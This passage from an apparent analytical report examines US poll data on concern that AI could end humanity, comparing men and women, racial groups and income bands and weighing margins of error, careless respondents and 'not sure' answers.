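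Newer research suggests the problem has persisted. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents that Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. It included four trap questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had) or used a made-up social network called Fizzypress (6%). Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. That share was 22 points higher among Hispanic respondents than white ones, and 9 points higher among men than women. Mercer cautions that this doesn't make Hispanic people poor survey-takers. Many of the people who said yes and identified as Hispanic probably weren't Hispanic. They may have claimed to be because pollsters want Hispanic respondents, or because they say yes to everything.

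Bogus respondents also favour answers near the top of a list. Moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 12 points among Hispanic respondents, 8 among Black respondents and 6 among white respondents. The average increase was 9 points for men and 5 for women. Mercer used the largest effect on each question, so these averages overstate the typical effect, but the order of the answers could still change a gap between groups by several points. Pollsters can balance this effect by reversing the order for half the sample.

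Screening respondents only partly solves the problem. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the effect of answer order among Hispanic respondents from 12 points to 5, and an automated screening service did nearly as well. Checking names and addresses against voter records made the data worse, because it excluded the people who declined to give them, who were about half the sample and mostly honest.

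Mercer found that careless answers weren't random. Respondents who wrote nonsense in a text box said they had voted for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points. In an earlier study of the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by even wider margins. Many careless respondents may therefore simply name the winner. Nobody has shown which way they lean on AI and extinction. Mercer's sample came from an online marketplace rather than YouGov's own panel, so his rates don't apply to YouGov's polls.

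### The zombie option

YouGov's list of causes happens to include "a zombie apocalypse", which works almost like an attention check. In August, 2% of white respondents, 3% of Hispanic respondents and 9% of Black respondents chose it. The seven-point gap between Black and white respondents is just above its margin of error of about six points, and may mean that more Black respondents were clicking without reading.

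The rest of that column suggests otherwise. People clicking at random would have chosen the other unlikely options about as often as zombies, yet only 3% of Black respondents chose an alien invasion and 3% a solar flare. Random clicking can therefore account for about three points on any option, including the 17% who chose AI. The 9% who chose zombies were about 13 of 145 people before weighting, and some may have been joking or thinking of a pandemic. In September the figure was 3%. The pattern also doesn't match Pew's research, in which false answers were concentrated in the Hispanic column.

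"Don't know" answers may matter more, because they can make a group with many undecided people look less worried than it is. In August, 21% of Black respondents answered "don't know", against 7% of white respondents. Among the rest, about 22% of Black and 17% of white respondents chose AI. That gap could also easily be due to chance, but it is several times larger than the published one.

### People in no column

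The August table has a fourth column for race, headed "Other", which covers 84 people. It contains only asterisks because YouGov doesn't publish percentages for groups that small. This is sensible, given how imprecise such percentages can be. In an example from AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' professional association, a poll of 1,000 adults includes 30 Asian respondents, and any figure for them could be off by 18 points either way. But withholding the percentages also means that the table has no figures for Asian Americans or Native Americans.

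Some pollsters publish the merged group anyway. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, has an "Asian / Other" column based on 65 people. About 60% of them are Asian, 17% are American Indian or Alaska Native, and the rest are of another race. The poll also reports results for 55 Hispanic voters, with a margin of error of about 18 points after accounting for weighting.

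Merging groups matters more when their views differ, as they may on AI in general. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, surveyed 5,119 adults from Pew's probability panel. Among Asian adults, 24% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 40% of all adults. If the other members of a merged group held the national view, a column that was 60% Asian would show about 30%, which is too high for its Asian members and too low for the rest. The question measured general concern about AI, so it doesn't show whether Asian Americans also differ on extinction risk.

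Even that large survey's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Weighting can't fix this, because it uses Asian adults who speak English to represent those who don't, and the two groups may differ in income, work and how much they have heard about AI. Any poll conducted only in English has the same problem with Hispanic adults who mainly speak Spanish.

YouGov's three income bands contain 984 of the 1,128 respondents. The other 144, or 13%, presumably declined to give their income. If rich people are especially reluctant to do so, the top band leaves out some of the people the critics have in mind.

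## Are women more or less worried than men?

Women and men are about equally worried that AI could end humanity. In March 2025, YouGov found that 37% of women and 36% of men were at least somewhat concerned about this. A year later, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which asked about "a technology" instead of AI, found 41% of women and 40% of men concerned. In the same two polls, however, women were about ten percentage points more likely than men to think AI is bad for society.

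Neither poll shows that men are more worried than women, though they should be if the critics are right. How far the polls rule out such a gap depends on their margins of error and, more than usual, on the people who said they weren't sure.

### The extinction question, answer by answer

The table gives every answer by gender. The last two rows are calculated from YouGov's rounded percentages.

| Answer | Men, March 2025 | Women, March 2025 | Men, early 2026 | Women, early 2026 |
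|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 14% | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Somewhat concerned | 22% | 23% | 24% | 28% |
| Not very concerned | 32% | 22% | 27% | 25% |
| Not at all concerned | 20% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| Not sure | 12% | 18% | 12% | 16% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 36% | 37% | 40% | 41% |
| The same, leaving out "not sure" | 41% | 45% | 45% | 49% |

Women were one point more concerned than men in both the 2025 and 2026 polls. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. It would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of at least 7.6 points in 2025, when 529 men and 601 women answered the question, or 5.6 points in 2026, when 1,004 men and 1,171 women did. Pooling the polls leaves the gap at one point and cuts the margin to about 4.5, so women could plausibly be as much as five or six points more concerned than men, or men three or four points more concerned than women. These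 results are enough to reject the idea that extinction is mainly a male worry, but not to show that men and women are equally concerned.

The two questions differ in wording, although men and women in each poll were asked the same one. Someone worried about "a technology" in the 2026 survey might have had nuclear weapons in mind. But many respondents were probably thinking of AI, because the survey had already asked about it several times and the question just before this one was whether a technology would become more intelligent than people.

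YouGov's 2025 list of possible causes of extinction gave nearly the same result, with women one point more likely than men to pick AI.

Adding "very" and "somewhat" concerned together doesn't seem to hide a difference in intensity between men and women. In 2025, the same percentage of men and women were very concerned. In 2026, the percentage was three points higher among men, which is within the four-point margin of error for that comparison.

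Careless respondents are a more serious problem. Mercer's study of opt-in samples found that men were nine percentage points more likely than women to fail a trap question. If the same were true of YouGov's panel, and the careless men chose one of the two "concerned" answers four-fifths of the time, this would add about four points to the men's figure and could hide a real gap of about five. But that much careless answering should also have shrunk the gender gaps on other questions with the same answer scale, and some of those gaps were still large. In the 2025 poll, 52% of women and 44% of men were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs.

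### What "not sure" does to the gap

Men were more likely than women to say they were *not* concerned, by 52% to 45% in 2025 and 49% to 42% in 2026. With both years pooled, the gap is seven points with a margin of error under five, so it is probably real. However, women were no more likely than men to say they were concerned.

Both can be true because women were more likely than men to answer "not sure" (18% to 12% in 2025 and 16% to 12% in 2026). Each year's difference only just reaches its margin of error, but pooling the two years gives a gap of nearly five points, well above its margin of about three.

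Leaving out undecided respondents in the 2025 poll raises concern from 37% to 45% among women and from 36% to 41% among men, so the gap grows from one point to four. The gap also grows in 2026, when concern becomes 49% among women and 45% among men. The pooled gap is still smaller than the five points needed to show a difference between women and men. Its range does shift towards women, and now runs from women being almost nine points more concerned to men being about one point more concerned.

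Which version is better depends on what "not sure" means. Dropping these people means assuming that, if pressed, they would divide the same way as everyone else of their gender. That is reasonable if they simply hadn't thought about the question. But someone who can't say whether they are concerned about human extinction probably isn't very worried about it, and counting these people as unconcerned brings back the one-point gap.

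A rougher test is to count as concerned all the extra women who were undecided, beyond the share of men who were. In 2025 these were 6% of all women, and counting them this way would have given women a seven-point lead, slightly too small to be convincing. In 2026 the lead would have been five points, again slightly too small, although the two polls combined would have been convincing. So women could be modestly more worried than men, but only if undecided women lean heavily towards worry. For the gap to be large, undecided men would also have to lean the other way.

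In the 2025 poll, men and women were equally likely to be unsure what AI would do to society (12%) or to their own lives (15%), so women weren't simply more reluctant to answer questions. But women were more often unsure about the narrower subjects of AI concentrating power in technology companies (17% against 9% of men), helping criminals (18% against 10%) and reinforcing social biases (25% against 16%). Perhaps people who have followed AI less closely can say whether they like the sound of it but hesitate over a specific outcome such as extinction.

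The Quinnipiac University Poll avoids much of this problem by not offering a "not sure" option. People who might otherwise have chosen it, probably more women than men, have to pick a side. Quinnipiac's gender gap could therefore differ from YouGov's by several points even if respondents to both polls held the same views.

### A wider gap over AI in general

The gender gap is much larger for general concern about AI than for concern about extinction. The next table compares some of those results with the extinction figures and shows the gap each comparison would need. All the results come from the same two YouGov polls.

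| View | Men | Women | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (2025) | 36% | 37% | 1 point | 7.6 points |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (2026) | 40% | 41% | 1 point | 5.6 points |
| Feel "concerned" about advances in AI (2025) | 41% | 52% | 11 points | 7.9 points |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (2025) | 35% | 46% | 11 points | 7.7 points |
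| AI's effects on society have been negative (2026) | 38% | 48% | 10 points | 5.6 points |
| AI's effects on my own life will be negative (2025) | 25% | 31% | 6 points | 7.1 points |
| Technology's effects on society have been negative (2026) | 21% | 31% | 10 points | 4.9 points |

The gender gap is wider in the society row than in the extinction row, and this difference is unlikely to be chance. In 2026 the difference was nine points, with a margin of error of at most about eight points if people who dislike AI also tend to fear extinction. "Not sure" answers don't explain it either. Without them, the gap over AI's effects on society grows to about 12 points in both polls, three times the gap over extinction.

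The last row suggests that some of women's greater unease has little to do with AI itself. Women were ten points more likely than men to say that technology had been bad for society, the same gap as for AI. Similarly, 48% of men but only 35% of women called the effects of computers very positive. People who think technology has generally made life worse have a reason to be wary of AI, whatever they think about extinction risk.

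Other polls have also found men more positive about AI than women. When Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in August 2024, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Its 2025 survey of 25 countries also found men generally more enthusiastic than women. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey, describes growing unease over AI in daily life. A rise in concern across the whole public could leave the gender gap wider, narrower or unchanged.

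King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), based on an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, found that 44% of women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity and 18% agreed. Among all respondents, 39% disagreed and 24% agreed, so men must have been more evenly divided. Women were also more likely to disagree (41%) than agree (22%) that AI would improve their own lives. The question about humanity doesn't measure concern about extinction, since someone can think AI is bad for humanity because it spreads lies or makes people lazy.

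A Fox News poll from April 2026 found that 60% of American women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, making them one of the more pessimistic groups in the poll. Because the group is defined by both gender and education, the figure alone can't show how much each matters.

The size of the gap also depends on whether "somewhat concerned" answers are counted along with "very concerned" ones. In YouGov's 2025 poll, women were more likely than men to be very concerned about most of the harms listed. Half of women and 39% of men were very concerned that people would become more dependent on technology. For mental health problems, the figures were 38% and 28%. Both gaps disappear when "somewhat concerned" answers are included, with 80% of both men and women concerned about dependence and 65% of both concerned about mental health. Men and women mostly recognise the same dangers,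 but women feel more strongly about many of them. Extinction was unusual among the harms in the poll because women were not more likely than men to be very concerned about it.

### Gambles and jobs

Magistro and colleagues (2026, PNAS Nexus) made the most direct attempt to explain why women are more sceptical of AI than men. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in late 2023 and asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, with a higher score meaning more weight on the risks. Women's average score was 4.87, 11% higher than men's 4.38.

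The researchers tested two possible reasons. Women might be more averse to risk, which the survey measured with a lottery question that offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble. People who take the sure gain even when the gamble would pay as much on average are averse to risk. Women might also have more to lose because their work is more exposed to AI, so the researchers measured the exposure of respondents' jobs too.

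Two women could give the same answer in a poll for different reasons. A woman whose office job AI can easily do may oppose AI because she expects to lose by it, even if she is comfortable with risk. A woman whose job is safe may oppose it because its effects are uncertain. Retraining or a different job might change the first woman's mind, while the second would need better evidence about what AI will do.

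In an experiment in the same study, researchers varied how certain AI's economic benefits were. Women's support rose as the benefits became more certain, bringing it closer to men's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between gender, lottery choices and opinions. It suggests that many of the sceptical women objected to the risk rather than to AI itself, and would support AI if the gains were dependable.

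That was three years ago, when far fewer people used AI at work. Women who were judging an unfamiliar technology then may since have gained experience of it, good or bad. YouGov's general questions still showed a gender gap in 2025 and 2026, so the scepticism persisted, but its causes may have changed.

### Why the explanation may not reach extinction

The part of the explanation about jobs has no obvious bearing on extinction. AI may threaten a bookkeeper's job more than a roofer's, but human extinction would kill both workers, so women would have no more to lose than men. Men and women are about equally concerned about extinction, as we would expect if exposure at work were the whole cause of the gender gap in general concern about AI.

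Aversion to risk is harder to dismiss, because it seems that it should apply to extinction as well as money. A person who turns down a fair bet over money should be even less willing to gamble with the human race. If women are more averse to risk, they would seem likely to worry more about extinction.

The lottery and the YouGov question measure different things, so a gender gap in one need not appear in the other. The lottery shows whether someone would accept a gamble at given odds. YouGov asks how concerned people are about one bad outcome, without giving odds or offering a gamble. Two people could be equally concerned about extinction but disagree about whether AI's benefits are worth the danger. If women are more likely than men to think they aren't, the difference should show up more in what they want done about AI than in how concerned they say they are.

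There is a hint in the YouGov poll from early 2026 that women may be less willing than men to accept the same risk of extinction. Women and men were equally concerned about a technology ending the human race, but 72% of women and 61% of men wanted technology companies to be more regulated, a gap about twice its margin of error. This is only a hint, because people have many other reasons to want regulation, and women in the poll were also more negative about technology. A better test would ask men and women whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction, such as one in a hundred, in return for a stated benefit.

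Magistro's experiment changed how certain the gains were, but an extinction question doesn't mention gains. When YouGov asked Americans in 2025 which words described their feelings about advances in AI, some of the widest gender gaps were in positive feelings. Thirty-two percent of men and 17% of women felt hopeful, while 28% of men and 18% of women were impressed. The share who felt scared was 22% for both. These results fit the idea that women doubt the promises made for AI more than men do, without being more frightened by it, although women were also much more likely to choose "concerned".

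Men's higher opinion of AI could even raise their concern about extinction, because people who are impressed by AI may find it easier to believe that it could become powerful enough to end the human race. In early 2026, 67% of men and 63% of women thought it at least somewhat likely that a technology would become more intelligent than people, or said that one already was. The gap is within its margin of error, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, women's greater wariness of AI and men's greater belief in its power could cancel out, leaving men and women with similar overall levels of concern.

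The polls don't distinguish that possibility from the simpler one that men and women think about extinction in much the same way. Researchers could help settle this by putting Magistro's lottery question and YouGov's extinction question in the same survey and checking whether people who avoid gambles are more concerned about extinction. If they are, and women are still no more concerned than men, something else must be offsetting women's caution.

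### Where men are as worried as women, or more so

As with extinction, men and women are about equally likely to be concerned about some other dangers of AI. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 76% of both men and women were at least somewhat concerned about people spending less time together face to face, as were 79% of men and 80% of women about AI manipulating human behaviour. Women were again more likely to be *very* concerned.

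Men were more concerned than women about a few dangers. AI concentrating power in technology companies concerned 79% of men and 69% of women, a gap larger than its margin of error of about seven points. Men were also more concerned about crime (75% to 71%) and the reinforcement of social biases (67% to 61%).

However, most of the gap between men and women comes from women's "not sure" answers. Among people who gave an opinion about bias, 81% of women and 80% of men were concerned. On crime, the gap reverses, with 87% of women and 83% of men concerned. Men were still more concerned only about the power of technology companies, by 87% to 83%, and that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

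## Are Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans more or less worried than white Americans?

Black and Hispanic Americans seem at least as worried as white Americans that AI could end humanity, and white Americans are more likely to say they aren't concerned about it. Black and Hispanic Americans are nonetheless less pessimistic about AI in general. Asian Americans are the most optimistic, but polls about extinction either combine them with other groups or leave them out of the tables.

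### The extinction question since 2023

The largest and oldest sample comes from April 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults the question. Black respondents appeared somewhat more concerned than white, Hispanic or other respondents. The people who noted this at the time judged it by eye and ran no statistical tests. But in a sample that size, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than about three points between Black and white respondents, so the difference may well have been real.

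Three later polls show whether it lasted. YouGov repeated the question in March 2025, asked about "a technology" instead of AI in early 2026, and returned to the original wording in *AI* (2026), a survey taken from 31 March to 2 April. In the table, "concerned" includes people who are very or somewhat concerned. The last column is calculated from rounded percentages.

| Poll | Group | People interviewed | Very concerned | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure | Concerned, leaving out "not sure" |
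|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, AI | White | 710 | 12% | 37% | 51% | 13% | 42% |
| | Black | 155 | 23% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 47% |
| | Hispanic | 157 | 15% | 33% | 43% | 24% | 43% |
| | Other | 108 | 18% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| February–March 2026, "a technology" | White | 1,408 | 14% | 40% | 48% | 12% | 45% |
| | Black | 278 | 18% | 44% | 36% | 21% | 55% |
| | Hispanic | 319 | 15% | 46% | 40% | 13% | 53% |
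| March–April 2026, AI | White | 722 | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% | 51% |
| | Black | 141 | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% | 58% |
| | Hispanic | 156 | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% | 63% |

Black respondents were more concerned than white respondents in every poll, but only by two to four points. In any one of these polls, a gap would have to reach nine to twelve points to be good evidence of a real difference. If the two groups held the same views, three results in a row would still point the same way as the 2023 result about one time in eight. Pooling the polls gives 43% of Black and 40% of white respondents concerned, with a margin of about six points on the gap. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from white Americans being three points more worried to Black Americans being nine points more worried. These figures don't rule out the critics' account, but they leave little room for it.

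Hispanic respondents were four points less concerned than white respondents in 2025 and four to six points more concerned in 2026. None of these gaps exceeds its margin of error either, and the pooled gap is three points, the same as the Black–white gap.

The difference is clearer in the share of respondents who were very concerned. Across the three polls, 21% of Black respondents were very concerned, compared with 13.5% of white respondents, a gap well outside its five-point margin of error. The share was 18% among Hispanic respondents, but nearly all of their difference from white respondents comes from the last poll, so it is less reliable.

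Among white respondents, 47% said they were not concerned, compared with 38% of both Black and Hispanic respondents. That nine-point gap also exceeds its margin of error, which is about six points. The gap in concern is smaller because more Black and Hispanic respondents answered "not sure" (19% of each, against 13% of white respondents). Responses differed between men and women in much the same way. Excluding those who were not sure, 53% of both Black and Hispanic respondents were concerned, compared with 46% of white respondents, and these gaps just exceed their margins of error.

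Some people may be undecided about whether AI could kill everyone because they know less about what it can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave voters a 16-item test of what AI can already do. Of the 15% who scored lowest, 23% were Hispanic and 19% were Black, while 72% of the top quarter were white.

By contrast, the groups picked AI at almost the same rate in YouGov's two 2025 polls on likely causes of extinction. So Black and Hispanic Americans may worry more about AI ending humanity without being more likely to rank it above nuclear war or a pandemic.

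### Less gloom about AI in general

White respondents are the most worried group when asked about AI's effects in general. In the last of those three YouGov polls, 48% of white respondents expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 30% of Black respondents. Other pollsters find the same order, among them Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which campaign videos win support for Democrats. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports an online poll from early 2026 in which 47% of Black respondents were optimistic about AI's future development and 33% were pessimistic. White respondents were almost evenly divided.

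Each cell below gives the favourable share first and the unfavourable share second.

| Poll | What it measured | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | AI's effects on society will be positive / negative | 27% / 44% | 34% / 34% | 32% / 28% | – |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | AI's effects on society have been positive / negative | 27% / 47% | 34% / 33% | 39% / 35% | – |
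| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI's effects on society will be positive / negative | 31% / 48% | 33% / 30% | 28% / 39% | – |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | AI's impact on society over 20 years will be positive / negative | 15% / 43% | 15% / 35% | 18% / 36% | 30% / 24% |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Optimistic / pessimistic about AI's development | No degree: 41% / 43%; degree: 46% / 44% | 47% / 33% | 46% / 36% | 48% / 36% |
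| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Excited about AI / concerned about its risks | 15% / 62% | 27% / 36% | 24% / 37% | Asian and other: 26% / 50% |

Black Americans in these polls were mostly less negative about AI than white Americans, rather than more enthusiastic. The unfavourable share was at least eight points lower among Black than white respondents in all six polls, but the favourable share was only sometimes higher. In the Blue Rose poll, the optimistic share was one point higher among Black respondents than among white graduates, and Gottfried and colleagues, who drew on Pew Research Center's probability panel, found Black respondents no more optimistic than white respondents. Many of the Black respondents who didn't call AI bad for society were neutral instead. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 29% of Black respondents expected AI's effects to be neither positive nor negative, compared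 with 14% of white respondents.

How much optimism a poll finds depends partly on its wording. Blue Rose found 44% of Americans optimistic about "the future development" of AI, but only 18% optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole. People may expect AI to improve without expecting society to improve. Blue Rose gives a racial breakdown only for the first wording, so racial groups might rank differently on the second.

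### Asian adults in Pew's survey

The best general evidence on race comes from Gottfried and colleagues, whose Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 was large enough to report Asian adults separately. Seventy percent of Asian adults use AI chatbots, compared with 49% of Black and Hispanic adults and 46% of white adults. Forty-seven percent of Asian adults use one daily, about twice the share in any other group, and 68% have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 41% to 44% of the other groups.

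Asian adults also use chatbots for more things. Among people with jobs, 60% of Asian adults use them for work, compared with 36% or 37% in the other groups. Asian adults are also roughly twice as likely as white or Black adults to use them for medical advice (39% do). Black and white adults differ less, but Black adults are more likely to get news (18% versus 10%) and emotional support (15% versus 7%) from a chatbot.

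Asian adults were the only group in which more people expected AI to help them personally over the next 20 years (41%) than to harm them (20%). Among white adults, 21% expected help and 33% expected harm. Among Black adults, 20% expected help, 26% expected harm and 27% were not sure. Asian adults were only slightly more positive than negative about AI's effect on society as a whole, and their most common answer was that it would be equally good and bad (38%).

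Asian adults used chatbots more and were more optimistic about AI than other adults, even after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. Those factors matter because Asian Americans are on average younger, better educated and better paid than white Americans, and young people, graduates and high earners tend to use new technology more. There are other possible explanations, such as Asian adults being more likely to work with computers. Using chatbots every day could also make people more hopeful, or hopeful people could be more likely to try chatbots.

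Asian adults are the most optimistic racial group about AI's next 20 years, but majorities of every group, including around six in ten Asian adults, told Pew that AI is advancing too fast. Pew's race report has no question about extinction, so it remains unknown whether Asian adults are also the least afraid of dying from AI. The closest evidence is the "Other" column in YouGov's March 2025 poll, which combined Asian respondents with Native Americans and others. In that group, 37% expected AI to be good for society and 40% were concerned that it would end the human race. Both figures were higher than among white respondents, but the group included only 108 people, so neither difference is strong evidence.

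### Losing control of AI

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about the related risk of losing control of AI, but not about extinction itself. Among white voters, 85% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of more powerful AI systems and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, as did 85% of Hispanic voters, 79% of Black voters and 80% of the combined Asian and other group. The institute also asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 84% of white voters, 82% of Hispanic voters, 75% of Black voters and 71% of the Asian and other group said they should.

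On the same poll's question about AI in general, 62% of white voters but only 36% of Black voters were more concerned than excited. That 26-point gap shrinks to six points on the statement about losing control, partly because agreement is at 84%, which leaves little room for groups to differ. The statement combines a warning with a demand that is hard to refuse. The poll's campaigning sponsor has an interest in high total agreement, but it would gain nothing obvious from making Black and white voters look alike.

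The Hispanic results are close to useless because they come from only 55 people. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 75% of them chose the ban, more than in any other racial group. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 17% chose the ban. Support for a ban also fell in every other group, and from 63% to 21% among all voters, so the drop is believable, but the sample is too small to show that Hispanic voters favor a ban more than other groups do.

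### How hope and fear can go together

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 33% of Black respondents expected AI to be good for society and 45% were concerned about extinction. All of the optimists could also be concerned about extinction, or none of them could be. Black opinion might just be more spread out than white opinion, with more people at both ends. YouGov's published tables don't cross the two questions within each racial group, so they can't settle this.

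Blue Rose's results suggest that many Americans are hopeful about AI but fear a much more powerful version. Blue Rose found that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's development, and 69% thought AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% must have held both opinions.

A stronger belief in AI's power could raise both hope and fear, as may also be true of men. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, 69% of Black respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become more intelligent than people, or already was, compared with 58% of white respondents. In spring 2026, 47% of Black and 49% of Hispanic respondents thought AI systems would probably or definitely become conscious, or already had, compared with 36% of white respondents. These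 results give the explanation some support, but the first gap barely reaches the margin of error, and it was only three points a year later, when YouGov asked about "a technology".

Age could explain part of the racial gaps, because Black and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than white Americans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 49% of voters under 35 were white, compared with 90% of those aged 65 and over. In March 2025, age looked like a good explanation for the racial difference in pessimism, because only 26% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 54% of those over 65. A year later both age groups were at 44%, yet the gap between Black and white respondents had grown from 10 points to 18. Age is an even weaker explanation for differences in fear of extinction. In March 2025 people under 30 were the least concerned, which should have lowered the Black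 and Hispanic figures.

Black Americans are more religious on average than white Americans, and someone who expects the world to end may find it easier to imagine AI ending it. This is hard to test because none of the YouGov tables splits the extinction question by religion. There is a little evidence against it: Black respondents picked AI as a cause of extinction less often in YouGov's September 2025 poll, which asked about God and the Rapture first, than in August. The drop could be due to chance, but thinking about the end times evidently didn't make them more likely to pick AI.

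People's fear of AI may depend more on who will control it than on the technology itself. Black respondents don't seem to distrust AI itself. In spring 2026, 33% of them trusted it at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 21% of white respondents. But they have less faith in some of the people who might use it. When asked whether they trusted military leaders or the military's AI systems more with decisions about deadly force, 59% of white respondents chose the leaders, compared with 42% of Black and 37% of Hispanic respondents. Hardly anyone in any group chose the AI.

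That fits the idea that people who distrust those in power expect them to handle a dangerous technology badly. But if Black respondents feared reckless companies and generals, they might be expected to want stricter rules, and only 30% wanted AI to be much more regulated, compared with 51% of white respondents. Perhaps people who distrust institutions also distrust regulators. To find out, YouGov would have to ask people who they think would cause the catastrophe.

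**Experience of discrimination.** Black respondents were far more likely than white ones to be very concerned about technology's effects on discrimination (43% to 23%). But if experiencing discrimination made them more afraid of AI in general, they should also be more pessimistic about its effects on society, and in every poll they are less pessimistic. It could still affect their views on extinction alone. People with reason to think that others place little value on their lives may find it easier to believe in a disaster that nobody bothers to prevent, but this is speculation that no poll has tested.

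### Or is it how people fill in surveys?

The order of the answer options could explain both the hope and the fear. YouGov lists "very positive", "a great deal" of trust and "very concerned" first in three separate questions. Any group with more people who click the first answer will look unusually keen on AI and afraid of it.

The spring 2026 poll has a pattern of that kind. Black respondents were eight points more likely than white respondents to say AI's effects on society would be very positive, ten points more likely to say the same of its effects on their own lives, and between four and fifteen points more likely to trust it "a great deal" with each of four tasks. Those six gaps average nine points. The gap on being very concerned about extinction was only slightly larger, at eleven points.

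Careless clicking can't fully explain the pattern, which breaks down on other questions. In the March 2025 poll, which used the same scale of concern for a long list of dangers, 39% of Black respondents were very concerned about AI spreading political propaganda, compared with 57% of white respondents. If a fifth of Black respondents had clicked carelessly and picked the top answer 40% of the time, while the rest answered as white respondents did, the share very concerned about propaganda would have fallen only from 57% to 54%. The share very concerned about extinction would have risen from 14% to 19%. That five-point rise is about half of the gap in the spring 2026 poll. Most people in these groups seem to have read the questions, though the size of the extinction gap may be exaggerated.

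Other results suggest that YouGov's smaller subgroups aren't quite typical. In March 2025, 27% of its Black respondents used AI tools at least daily, compared with 7% of its white respondents. In Pew's probability panel, asked about chatbots eleven months later, 24% of Black and 20% of white adults used them daily. The questions differ and use was growing, but a 20-point gap and a four-point gap are hard to reconcile. Black members of an opt-in panel may be keener on technology than Black Americans generally, which would help explain why they lean more positive about AI in YouGov's polls than in Pew's.

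In early 2026, 30% of YouGov's Hispanic respondents said they had worked in the technology industry, compared with 14% of white respondents. Some may have counted jobs in call centres or phone shops. Others were probably answering without reading the questions, and their answers are also included in the Hispanic figures on extinction.

These problems would matter less if a large probability-panel survey included the extinction question. Pew interviewed enough people in February 2026 to compare four racial groups, and we would have learned more about race and fear of extinction from one added question than from all three YouGov polls since 2025.

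### People without a column

YouGov's early 2026 poll had about 170 respondents who weren't in its white, Black or Hispanic columns, and its spring poll had about 80. Their answers count towards the national totals but don't appear in the race tables. The early 2026 group had more people than the "Other" column YouGov published in March 2025.

The data are weakest for Native Americans. Blue Rose reports that 43% of them were optimistic about AI's development and 39% pessimistic, but doesn't say how many it interviewed. The AI Policy Institute's merged column included only about 11 Native Americans. Pew's white, Black and Asian categories include only non-Hispanic people who report a single race, so a non-Hispanic person who reports being both Black and white is counted in the national figures but in none of the racial ones.

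Even the groups that pollsters report separately are broad. "Asian" covers families from India, China, Vietnam and the Philippines, and "Hispanic" covers both recent immigrants from Venezuela and Texans whose ancestors lived in Texas before it became part of the United States. A typical poll includes about 150 Hispanic respondents, too few for pollsters to tell whether Hispanic people of different backgrounds agree about AI in general or extinction risk in particular.

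## Are richer people, or people who work in technology, more worried?

Richer Americans don't seem more worried than poorer ones that AI could end humanity, and may be slightly less worried. In three YouGov polls from 2025 and 2026, concern was highest among people with family incomes under $50,000. People who have worked in technology are about as concerned as everyone else, although the poll that found this asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

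### Extinction concern by income

The table covers YouGov's March 2025 poll, its early 2026 poll about "a technology" and its spring 2026 poll. "Concerned" includes people who are very or somewhat concerned, and the last column is calculated from rounded percentages.

| Poll | Family income | People interviewed | Very concerned | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure | Concerned, leaving out "not sure" |
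|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, AI | Under $50,000 | 447 | 17% | 39% | 44% | 17% | 47% |
| | $50,000–100,000 | 356 | 12% | 36% | 53% | 11% | 40% |
| | $100,000 or more | 206 | 9% | 33% | 60% | 7% | 35% |
| February–March 2026, "a technology" | Under $50,000 | 834 | 17% | 43% | 43% | 15% | 50% |
| | $50,000–100,000 | 618 | 13% | 40% | 47% | 13% | 46% |
| | $100,000 or more | 489 | 13% | 41% | 48% | 11% | 46% |
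| March–April 2026, AI | Under $50,000 | 410 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 20% | 60% |
| | $50,000–100,000 | 305 | 14% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 51% |
| | $100,000 or more | 254 | 15% | 43% | 46% | 11% | 48% |

In both polls that named AI, concern fell as income rose, and the lowest income band was six points more concerned than the highest. In the poll that didn't name AI, concern was nearly level across incomes, with a gap of two points in the same direction. None of these gaps is convincing alone, since each would have to be at least seven to eleven points, depending on the poll. Pooling the polls gives a gap of about four points with a margin of error of about five, so the poorest group could be anywhere from about nine points more concerned than the richest to about one point less.

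That counts against Chowdhury's explanation, which predicts that fear of the apocalypse rises with income. The only sign of such a rise was in the August 2025 list of possible causes of extinction, and it was gone by September.

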